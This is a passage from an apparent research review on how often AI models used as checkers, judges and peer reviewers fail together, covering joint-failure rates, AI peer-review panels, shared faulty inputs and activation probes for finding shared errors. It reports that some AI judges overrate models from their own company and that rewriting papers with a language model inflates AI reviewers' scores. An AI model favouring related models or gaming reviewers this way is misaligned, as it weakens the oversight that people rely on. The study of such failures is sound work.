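| Models | All wrong, common cause | All wrong, hidden-score model | All wrong, independent errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.63% | 2.63% | 0.97% |
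| 3 | 2.05% | 1.06% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 2.00% | 0.31% | 0.0009% |
| 10 | 2.00% | 0.05% | nearly 0 |

In the hidden-score calculation, every model has some chance of answering even the hardest question correctly, so a large enough group nearly always includes one that does. With a common cause, no model has any chance on some questions, and adding models can't bring β below 2%. Chen proved that the gap between the two cases keeps widening as the group grows.

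The hidden-score model does much better at predicting majority votes. According to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, the majority of an unlimited panel is wrong whenever the shared difficulty is high enough that each model is more likely to be wrong than right. With the numbers above, this happens on about 2.1% of the questions, almost the same as the 2% in the common-cause example. The two descriptions differ mainly in whether they predict that any model on the panel would object, which matters when one objection is enough to stop the work.

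### How often 67 models all fail

Chen measured β directly for models from 21 providers, including some small ones. Not every model took every test.

| Test | Answer format | Models | All wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Free response | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | Free response | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
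| Programming problems | Program | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Mix of four easier tests | Mixed | 15 | 16 of 480 | 3.3% | 1.9–5.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 15 | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.1–6.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

Even with a separate correlation for each pair of models, the hidden-score model predicted a β of only 2.3% on MATH-500, barely more than the 2.1% it predicted from the average correlation. Chen also tried a formula that makes extreme joint failures more likely, and it gave 2.6%. When Chen drew random groups from the 67 models, the predictions were right for pairs but increasingly too low for larger groups. On the programming problems, the observed rate was 3.1 times the prediction from the average correlation, with a 90% interval of 1.5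 to 6.2.

We would expect this pattern if every model gets some of the same questions wrong. The counts are small, though, and one more or one fewer programming problem would change β by 1.6 percentage points. The two mathematics tests are also closely related, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

### Weak models and lucky guesses

Adding a model to a group can lower β but can't raise it on the same questions. Even a very weak model will sometimes be right when all the others are wrong. The β of a pool of 67 models may therefore be much lower than that of the three or five a company would use as checks.

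The effect is greatest on multiple-choice tests, where a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. If 15 models guess at random among ten options, they all miss 21% of the time, compared with only 0.1% for 67 models. This may be why Chen found 6 joint failures in 200 MMLU-Pro questions with 15 models but only 1 in 124 with a larger pool, although these counts are too small to be sure.

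Lowering β this way doesn't necessarily make the safeguard better. A checker that rejects half of all work at random halves the share of defects that get past the whole group, but it also rejects half of the sound work.

Lucky guesses also affect Chen's comparison of answer formats. The GPQA-Diamond questions had produced no joint failures as multiple choice. Chen removed the four options and asked 18 leading models to write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions for which every model's answer could be graded. Among the 11 models with results in both formats, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

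Chen concludes that joint failure depends on the format of the answer rather than the subject. But with four options and this many models, at least one model would almost always guess right. Multiple choice can hide questions that no model can answer except by guessing, so the free-response result is probably a better guide to tasks such as writing code or reports. Seeing the options can also help a model legitimately, for example by ruling out impossible values.

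The 12.7% figure for β depends heavily on how the answers were graded. Five AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer matched the reference answer, and no judge graded its own model. β would have been 24.1% if a correct mark had required all five judges to agree, and 3.8% if one judge's approval had been enough. The judges mostly agreed with one another, but they could also share mistakes. The 51 questions without complete results were harder than average, so including them would probably have raised β.

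### Hard questions or faulty tests?

A wrong answer key can make every model's answer count as wrong, so faulty questions are more common among the questions that all models miss than in the test as a whole.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 250 questions from four benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault on only 12. On 143, the question or the reference answer was defective, and on the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. Coding tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, which found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions for 59.4% of them. Both audits started from one model's failures,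 but a test that rejects correct work would fail other models too.

Chen's mathematics figure may be too high. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports that Qwen3-235B solved 98.6% of the 500 questions in MATH-500 at least once in twelve attempts, leaving only seven unsolved. If Chen's 330 questions come from the same set, Qwen3-235B solved at least 10 of the 17 that all 67 of Chen's models supposedly failed. Those 67 include a version of Qwen3-235B.

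Some of this difference could be luck, because a model with twelve attempts may solve a problem it usually gets wrong. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the share of problems a model fails in a limited number of attempts is only an upper limit on the share it can never solve. But grading probably also played a part. Chen's best model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, while a majority vote among Qwen3-235B's attempts scored 95.2% in Liu's test. Chen acknowledges that automatic grading can penalise models that write long answers. Grading errors are less likely to affect the programming result, because Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which the grader accepted a solution already known to be correct.

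Liu also measured a narrower kind of joint failure, in which every model gives the same wrong answer, so comparing answers cannot reveal the error. This happened with four models from different developers on 0.4% of MATH-500 questions and 3.0% of GPQA questions. Some of the GPQA cases came from a shared convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. The GPQA figure may not apply to models working normally, since the four models' majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, compared with 85% for Chen's best model.

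β was much higher in a study of cancer treatment. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 treatment decisions, and none was right on 42.1% of them. The best model was right on 34.2%. Adding a second model raised the share with at least one right answer to 45.3%, and adding a third raised it to 50.7%, but all nine reached only 57.9%.

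These figures depend on a strict definition of a right answer. For 419 of the decisions, the answer key was the treatment doctors gave in a published case, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. All nine models failed on 66.4% of these, but recommending a different treatment was not necessarily bad medicine. On decisions based on clinical guidelines, all nine failed 35.7% of the time. Oncologists could trace 95% of the answers they checked in that key to the guidelines, so unsupported answers in the key explain few of those failures. The automatic scorer compares wording, so it may still have rejected some acceptable answers.

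### Applicants rejected by every employer

Joint rejection can also be a problem when models are not checking one another. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, all 20 would have rejected about 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews.

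Using different models still helped a lot. If all the firms had used one model with identical rankings, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Some of the 20% may have been poor fits whom every firm was right to reject, so the figure is not an error rate. Counting the unfair rejections would require reliable judgements of who was qualified.

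## What shared mistakes do to AI judges and reviewers

A judge that marks another model's answers without an answer key has to rely on its own idea of the right answer. If it simply compares each answer with the one it would have given, it marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also marks a right answer wrong whenever it would have got the question wrong. The error in the model's score is the difference between the two:

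$$\text{judged accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and grades two models, one weaker than itself and one stronger. Suppose also that when the judge and either model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Of 1,000 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
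|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 600 | 900 |
| Right answers the judge marks wrong | 50 | 140 |
| Wrong answers the judge marks right | 90 | 36 |
| Score from the judge | 640 | 796 |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 percentage points and underrates the stronger one by 10.4, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 15.6. A perfect model would score only 80%, because it would match the judge only where the judge is right, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100%. All the overrating comes from shared wrong answers, so if the judge and a model never made the same mistake, the judge could only underrate the model.

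Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the two leaderboards they studied. On Helm they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, and on Hugging Face the most accurate model with each base architecture. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Some also overrated other models from their own company by a large margin. The underrating is a particular problem for anyone who uses an established model to test a better new one, because the judge marks the new model down on the questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

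Goel and colleagues found a similar tendency. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, as measured by CAPA, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. The adjustment matters because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges.

Kim and colleagues compared only multiple-choice answers, so their judges did not read any reasoning. A judge that reads a full solution might notice a mistake it would otherwise have made itself. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* provides a little evidence on this. In that study, three models solved 15 competition problems and checked one another's solutions. Of the 11 errors, 8 were in solutions that ran out of space before the end, which a checker should easily notice. In 2 others, models had independently reached the same wrong answer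 through the same invalid step, and a checker that finds the step convincing is likely to approve it. With only 11 errors, the true share of these shared mistakes could be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge could also favour a related model without sharing any of its mistakes, for example because it prefers a familiar style. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges preferred their own outputs, possibly because the text was more familiar to them. In one of those experiments, a text scored higher when Claude was named as its author and lower when Gemini was, whichever model had written it. Hiding the author's name would remove the bias caused by the name, but the judge would still approve any mistake it shares with the author.

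A newer test found no sign that AI judges favour reviews by models from their own company. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave them to twelve AI review systems. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then decided whether each review had found each error. Eight of the systems used models from only one of these companies, so the researchers could compare that company's judge with the other two on the same reviews.

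On average, the same-company judge credited these systems with slightly fewer detections than the other judges did. The difference was 1.37 percentage points on the astrophysics papers and 0.17 on the machine-learning papers, where it was compatible with zero. When only one judge credited a review with finding the error, that judge came from the reviewer's company in 17% and 24% of cases. The share should have been more than a third if judges favoured their own family.

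These judges had a list of the planted errors, so they only had to check whether a review mentioned them. Their verdicts were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, so favouritism and shared mistakes about the science could have had little effect. Another panel had no such list and had to decide whether objections to unaltered papers were justified. Its members' verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for same-family preference on that harder task, which is much closer to what Kim and colleagues' judges had to do.

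Comparing the three judges with one another also can't reveal a bias they all share. One of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's verdicts on a single paper without knowing what the panel had decided, and disagreed with five. In all five, the panel had credited a review with finding an error and the researcher had not. Five cases are too few to establish that the judges share a bias toward leniency.

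Researchers still use models to judge related models. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied how AI code reviewers handle patches that look plausible but are wrong. For one research question, two Claude models classified the reviews, and one of them was also among the models being tested. No person checked these classifications. The results may still be right, but a misunderstanding shared by the reviewer and the classifier could have gone unnoticed.

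### Eight AI reviewers for 1,404 papers

Scientific peer review is a demanding test for a panel of models because reviewers have to find weaknesses that nobody has listed for them. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, then compared the models' reviews with the original human reviews.

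Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best. But the combined scores of all eight models were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

That difference in correlation is about large enough to explain the result. Suppose that individual models and people are equally accurate, and that errors correlate at 0.1 between people and 0.3 between models. The average score of eight models is then about as reliable as that of 3.1 people, according to the formula for the effective number of votes. If the correlation between models is 0.4, eight models are equivalent to 2.4 people. These correlations are invented, but the ratios of the model correlation to the human one, three and four, are within the range that Wei and colleagues found.

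Even with all their objections combined, the eight models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. A second group of human reviewers would also have missed some of them, because reviewers often raise different points about the same paper. Earlier research that Leysen and colleagues cite found that a model's feedback overlaps with a human review about as much as two human reviews overlap with each other. Some of the human reviewers' objections may have been mistaken. The main count gives the models no credit for weaknesses that only they noticed, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a news report on the study.

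King and Worthington (2026) rate single AI reviews even more highly. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, they report that AI reviews of journal articles were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' results, because a review can be excellent and still add little to seven others that make the same points. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and found that the AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, both about the same paper and across different papers.

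### Pooling objections instead of voting

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got a much more encouraging result from combining AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The first errors were too easy to find, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting information that a careful reviewer should ask for.

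The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the weakest, Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times uncovered no further errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the authors' statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about reporting all their measures. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the favourable ones. The systems had only the altered papers, so they had to work out that something was missing.

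The models' misses overlapped, although Litvak describes the models as surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they catch. If GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two commercial tools had missed errors independently, about 2 of the 100 errors would have escaped all five, but at least 7 did.

Pooling can work well despite this overlap because it keeps objections that only one reviewer raised, which a majority rule discards. In the table's invented example, three reviewers each catch 60 of 100 errors and raise 20 false objections. All three catch 35 of the errors, exactly two catch 21, only one catches 33, and none catches 11. The false objections overlap less, with 4 coming from all three reviewers, 6 from exactly two, and 36 from only one.

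| | One reviewer | Objections from at least two | All objections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors caught | 60 | 56 | 89 |
| False objections | 20 | 10 | 46 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 75% | 85% | 66% |

The correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.25 here, about the lowest average that Chen measured for language models. Compared with a single reviewer, pooling catches nearly 50% more errors but more than doubles the number of false objections. The majority rule halves false objections but catches fewer errors.

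Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much real AI reviewers overlap in the errors they catch. On the astrophysics papers, correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Skepthical, the researchers' own review system, and the coding agent Claude Code with detailed instructions were one of the less similar pairs, at 0.27. Skepthical caught 71% of the errors and Claude Code 61%, so together they would have caught just over 82%.

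For misrepresented citations, the correlation between these two systems was only about 0.04. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers and caught 47% of these errors. Claude Code could have retrieved them but never did, and it caught 27%. By the same calculation, the pair would have caught about 60%. Both systems used Claude models, though Skepthical also used others, so sharing a model did not prevent them from catching different errors.

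### The cost of false alarms

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The eleven configurations in the results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Some comments may correctly identify flaws that were already in the papers, but an editor would have to sort through all of them to find out. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments when it caught 71 errors, while Reviewer3 made 125 comments.

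Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the systems unaltered papers to measure false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers.

In their experiments, replacing a one-sentence request for a review with a short list of what to check raised the share of errors caught in astrophysics papers by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, but also raised the share of false objections from 1–9% to 17–27%. With much longer instructions, the models caught about as many errors on average and kept false objections at 3–6%, so better detection doesn't always bring more false objections. On the machine-learning papers, however, the longer instructions did not similarly reduce false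 objections.

False alarms do the most harm when a single objection is enough to reject a piece of work. If eight reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound papers, independently of the others, 57% of sound papers will receive at least one objection. If the reviewers all object to the same papers, only 10% will. Under this rule, reviewers who share mistakes therefore reject fewer sound papers than independent reviewers would, but they also accept more flawed ones.

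### Why the results differ

The way reviews are pooled explains part of the difference between Litvak's results and those of Wei and colleagues. If eight models are all too generous to the same paper, their average score will also be too high, whereas a combined list of objections improves whenever one reviewer adds a valid point.

But Wei and colleagues also pooled the models' objections, and together the models still missed 33–47% of the human reviewers' points, compared with 7% of Litvak's planted errors. The rest of the difference probably comes from what the models had to find. Most of Litvak's errors were changes to particular passages, and each had a definite answer. Human reviewers also raise matters of judgement, such as whether an idea is new enough or whether the paper needed another experiment. Litvak's 93% is therefore better evidence about finding definite errors than about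 peer review as a whole, and it may not apply even to definite errors that occur naturally in papers.

A model may also notice a problem without lowering its score much. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an experiment that changed five numbers in a paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews from each AI reviewer quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores fell only slightly. Some reviews may have repeated a number in a summary without objecting to it. Either way, an editor who read only the scores would have had little sign that anything was wrong.

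### When reviewers read one another's reviews

Conferences usually let reviewers discuss a paper before making a decision. This can help if one reviewer has noticed a serious flaw and persuades the others, but it can also make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate.

Suppose a paper deserves a score of 4 and three reviewers give it 4, 6 and 8. After reading the others' reviews, each moves halfway towards the average, so the scores become 5, 6 and 7. The scores are now closer together, but their average is still 6, two points too high, and the reviewer who gave the correct score has moved away from it. Someone who saw only the final scores would probably trust them more than the original scores, although they contain no new information about the paper.

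Wei and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. As their AI reviewers read the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision, the reviewers' judgements shifted together and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer to each other but not to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

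In another of their experiments, as Newsroom America describes it, nine models decided whether to accept each paper after reading its reviews. With AI reviews, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The conference had based its decisions partly on the human reviews, so anyone who reads those reviews is more likely to reach the same decision, and the difference doesn't show that the AI reviews caused nearly twice as many mistakes. Conference decisions are also a poor standard of correctness. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference in which two committees separately judged 882 submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

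People influence one another in similar ways. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an experiment with panels like those that assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more with one another, but different panels agreed less. If discussion mainly brought reviewers closer to the truth, the panels should have moved closer together too. In another experiment it cites, seeing lower scores from other evaluators moved people's own scores down by more than seeing higher scores moved them up. Human discussion is therefore an imperfect standard for AI reviewers.

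Reading other reviews too early can be especially harmful if the panel pools objections, because a reviewer who sees that nobody else has mentioned a problem may decide it isn't one and leave it out. Each reviewer can avoid this by writing a full list of objections before seeing anyone else's, and the panel can keep the original lists whatever the discussion concludes.

### Giving every checker the same faulty input

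Checkers that never see one another's verdicts can still make the same mistakes if they receive the same faulty material. Suppose several fact-checkers compare an article with the same database, and 2% of the article's claims repeat errors from that database. Every checker, however accurate, will approve those claims because they match the database.

A damaged input may also just make a task harder. Suppose eight checkers must each repair a corrupted record, and the damage comes in two equally likely versions. Each checker fails on one version 90% of the time and on the other 30% of the time, so it fails 60% of the time overall, whether the checkers receive the same version or each receives one at random. If each receives a version at random, all eight fail in 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of cases. If all eight receive the same version, they all fail in 21.5% of cases, almost always because they got the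 harder one.

In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) tested eight AI systems on repairing artificially corrupted records. Either all the systems received the same version of the damage, or each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. Their average failure rate was nearly the same in both cases, at 59.2% with separate versions and 59.9% with the same one. But the share of records that all eight failed to repair was about half again as high with the same version, at 7.0% compared with 4.6%.

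The effect is in the direction we would expect, but the result is tentative. Zinner reports that the study did not meet all the conditions set in advance for confirming the effect, partly because the analysis departed from the plan. Most of the joint failures were also unrelated to sharing a version. Even with separate versions, all eight systems failed together about three times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

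Zinner's earlier study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, had mixed results. Severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common, but problems with shared evidence had no clear effect on a panel of current models. Zinner had also predicted that drawing evidence from more varied sources would reduce joint failures more than replacing one of the models, and both tests contradicted this. Shared material may therefore cause joint failures, but how much it matters has to be measured for each task.

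A single remark in a document can influence every AI reviewer in the same direction, even reviewers that otherwise disagree. Leysen and colleagues gave 150 ICLR submissions to six AI reviewers and changed only the section in which authors disclose how they used AI. When this section denied any use of AI, the most generous reviewer rated 99% of the papers worth accepting and the strictest only 7%. Correlations between the models' rankings of the papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

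When the section instead stated that AI had done all the work, every reviewer's average rating fell, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points on a ten-point scale. A buyer who had chosen these reviewers because their rankings differed would still have found them all biased against such papers. The less extreme statement that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' supervision clearly lowered the ratings of only three of the six reviewers.

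Authors may be able to exploit a weakness that AI reviewers share. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If the same rewriting raises the scores from every model on a panel, adding more models doesn't protect against it.

Human reviewers can also become less independent if they consult similar models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have overlapped more, in both their points and their wording, since language models became common. The overlap also grew among reviews that AI-detection software did not flag. Some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from models. An editor who adds a human reviewer to get an independent opinion may still get one that a model helped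 to write.

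## Finding shared mistakes and choosing less correlated checkers

The measures of shared error described so far need an answer key, which a company usually lacks for the work it wants checked. Gorbett and colleagues studied how well two models' shared errors can be measured without one. They compared every pair among 15 models with published weights, drawn from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families and ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one sentence to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. Two models had no data for the film reviews, which left 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

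### A test that needs no answer key

The test uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

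In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs, so their rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten pairs, both models also accept the true claim. Since only one claim in each pair is true, these six pairs show that the rate is at least 6%, even without an answer key.

In the other four pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so they look like correct ones. Someone who sees that both models accepted "larger" and rejected "smaller" can't tell whether they were right without knowing which number is larger.

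Gorbett and colleagues proved that no other use of the same verdicts can raise the minimum without further assumptions. If both models accept only one claim in a pair, their verdicts would be the same whether that claim was true or false. Suppose that in the remaining 90 pairs of the example, both models accept only the true claim. Without an answer key, the verdicts would fit any rate of false agreement from 6% to 100%.

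When the models answered directly, the floor accounted for 71–98% of their false agreement, depending on the dataset. The share was this high partly because the models said yes too readily and so often accepted both claims. After the researchers adjusted the threshold for a yes to correct for this, the floor accounted for only 30–78%. The test detects the fewest shared mistakes in models that answer consistently, which are the ones a company would most want to use, so a floor near zero doesn't show that two models share few mistakes.

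With the adjusted threshold, 8–37% of the claims that two typical models both accepted were false on the three harder datasets with opposite claims. The provable floor on this share was 2–11%. For simple facts, less than 3% of the claims both accepted were false. Each pair of claims contained one true and one false claim, so the shares would probably be lower in work with fewer errors.

The two claims in each pair also have to contradict each other. If a company uses a program to write them and both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will count as sharing an error.

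### Reading activations instead of answers

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, may contain information that is missing from its answer. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether a claim is true. Some were mass-mean probes, which use the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and others used logistic regression.

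They set the thresholds so that each model's probe accepted the same share of claims as the model's answers did. The table splits the resulting false agreement into the part that independent errors would produce and the part that correlation adds.

| | Models' answers | Mass-mean probes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

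Nearly all the improvement came from accuracy. The probes' errors were no less correlated than the models' answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The probes also had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on labelled claims while the models answered without any examples.

### Pairing across families

Choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation of mass-mean probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

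Two of the five families had only one model each, and both were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Without these two models, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes, the reduction was still about one percentage point, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

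Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer can gain more by measuring specific pairs than by choosing models from different developers. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors can lead to more false agreement than choosing another pair. For simple facts, the least correlated pair had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. For questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose additional errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

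The models in these results judged fixed claims with a single yes or no, without reasoning first. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text another model wrote.

### Finding the false claims that both models accept

A company that knows how often two models share errors still doesn't know which accepted claims to recheck. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to rank those claims by how likely they were to be false. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random false claim above a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

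With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.64 on other datasets. For simple facts, rechecking the top tenth of the ranking found 78% of the false agreements on the training dataset's new claims and 38% on the other datasets. For some pairs of models, the detector did worse than chance on another dataset, so its ranking would have directed reviewers to the wrong claims.

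A detector trained on the better model of each pair did about as well as one trained on both. Logistic probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones scored 0.90. Shared errors therefore don't seem to have a pattern that appears only when we look at two models together.

A simpler method is to find the less certain of the two probes for each claim, then recheck the claims where that probe was closest to its threshold. This needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It scored 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. When reviewers could recheck a tenth of the accepted claims, about 23% of the claims this method selected were false, compared with 10% of randomly selected claims.

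### An audit of 18 models

With an answer key, it is possible to look for shared errors that are harder to explain by the difficulty of the questions. Kuai and colleagues use two measures for this. Their Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) compares how often two models fail together with how often they would if they failed independently on questions of the same difficulty:

$$\text{BEI} = \text{average over questions of } a\,(F - p_1 p_2)$$

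Here $F$ is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their expected failure rates at that difficulty, and $a$ is the share of the other models that answer correctly. Suppose 90% of the other models get an easy question right, and each of the two models has a 10% chance of failing it. If both fail, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89 to the total. If only 20% of the other models get a hard question right, and each of the two has an 80% chance of failing it, a joint failure adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07.

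The other measure, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), scores whether two models chose the same wrong option, giving more weight to matches that are less likely by chance. If $c$ is the chance that two models that are both wrong choose the same option, given how popular each option is with the other models, a match adds $-\log c \times (1 - c)$ and a mismatch subtracts $-\log c \times c$. With nine equally popular wrong options, a match adds 1.95. If one option accounts for 90% of the wrong answers, a match adds only about 0.04.

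The researchers calculated both measures from 1,000 biology and psychology questions. To test whether a judge approves too many wrong answers from models that share its errors, they then had three of the models judge answers to 1,000 law and business questions. For each judge, they calculated how much less often its approvals were correct for a particular model than for all models together. This shortfall had a rank correlation of 0.51 with BEI and 0.52 with CIG, compared with 0.44 and 0.46 for mathematics problems. The ordinary correlation between models hardly predicted the shortfall.

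The accuracy of the models being judged could explain part of this link. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 90% of the time, about 98% of the judge's approvals are correct. If a model is right 60% of the time, only about 87% are, although the judge is no more lenient towards it. Weaker models also have more errors to share with the judge, which can raise both BEI and CIG. Comparing equally accurate models would separate this effect from leniency towards related models.

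Kuai and colleagues then used the measures to weight the three judges' votes. They gave accurate judges more weight, but reduced a judge's weight if its errors overlapped with those of the other judges or of the model being judged. The table shows results on 500 questions they had not used to set the weights.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of approvals that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 84.7% | 87.0% |
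| Weights based on accuracy alone | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Weights based on accuracy and shared errors | 88.2% | 89.6% |

The full method was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than majority voting, but weighting by accuracy alone gained 3.4 points. The remaining 0.1 point is too small to show that correcting for shared errors helped.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives slightly more support to weighting by independence. It trained a program to combine the probability estimates of 15 models on 94 questions. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were and almost none with its accuracy. With only 15 models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Nine of the weights were negative, so the program lowered its estimate when those models gave a high probability. Such weights can be unstable when the models' estimates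 are closely related, and they might not work on new questions.

### Choosing models for a majority vote

Combining models can reduce accuracy if one of them is much better than the rest. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right only 89% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the strong one.

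Chen found this problem in the 455 groups of three that can be formed from fifteen real models. On average, the majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on the harder test, MMLU-Pro, and by 2 points on a mix of easier ones. Groups with less correlated errors seemed to lose less accuracy on the harder test, but the trend was not statistically significant.

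Chen then compared six models of similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%, with repeated answers from the best single model. When each side had three answers, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. We would expect this if the models' less correlated errors helped, because the gain could not have come from adding a more accurate model.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Chen repeated the comparison 60 times, dividing the models' answers differently each time, and the gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points. All 60 used the same questions, so this range doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

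### Checks of a different kind

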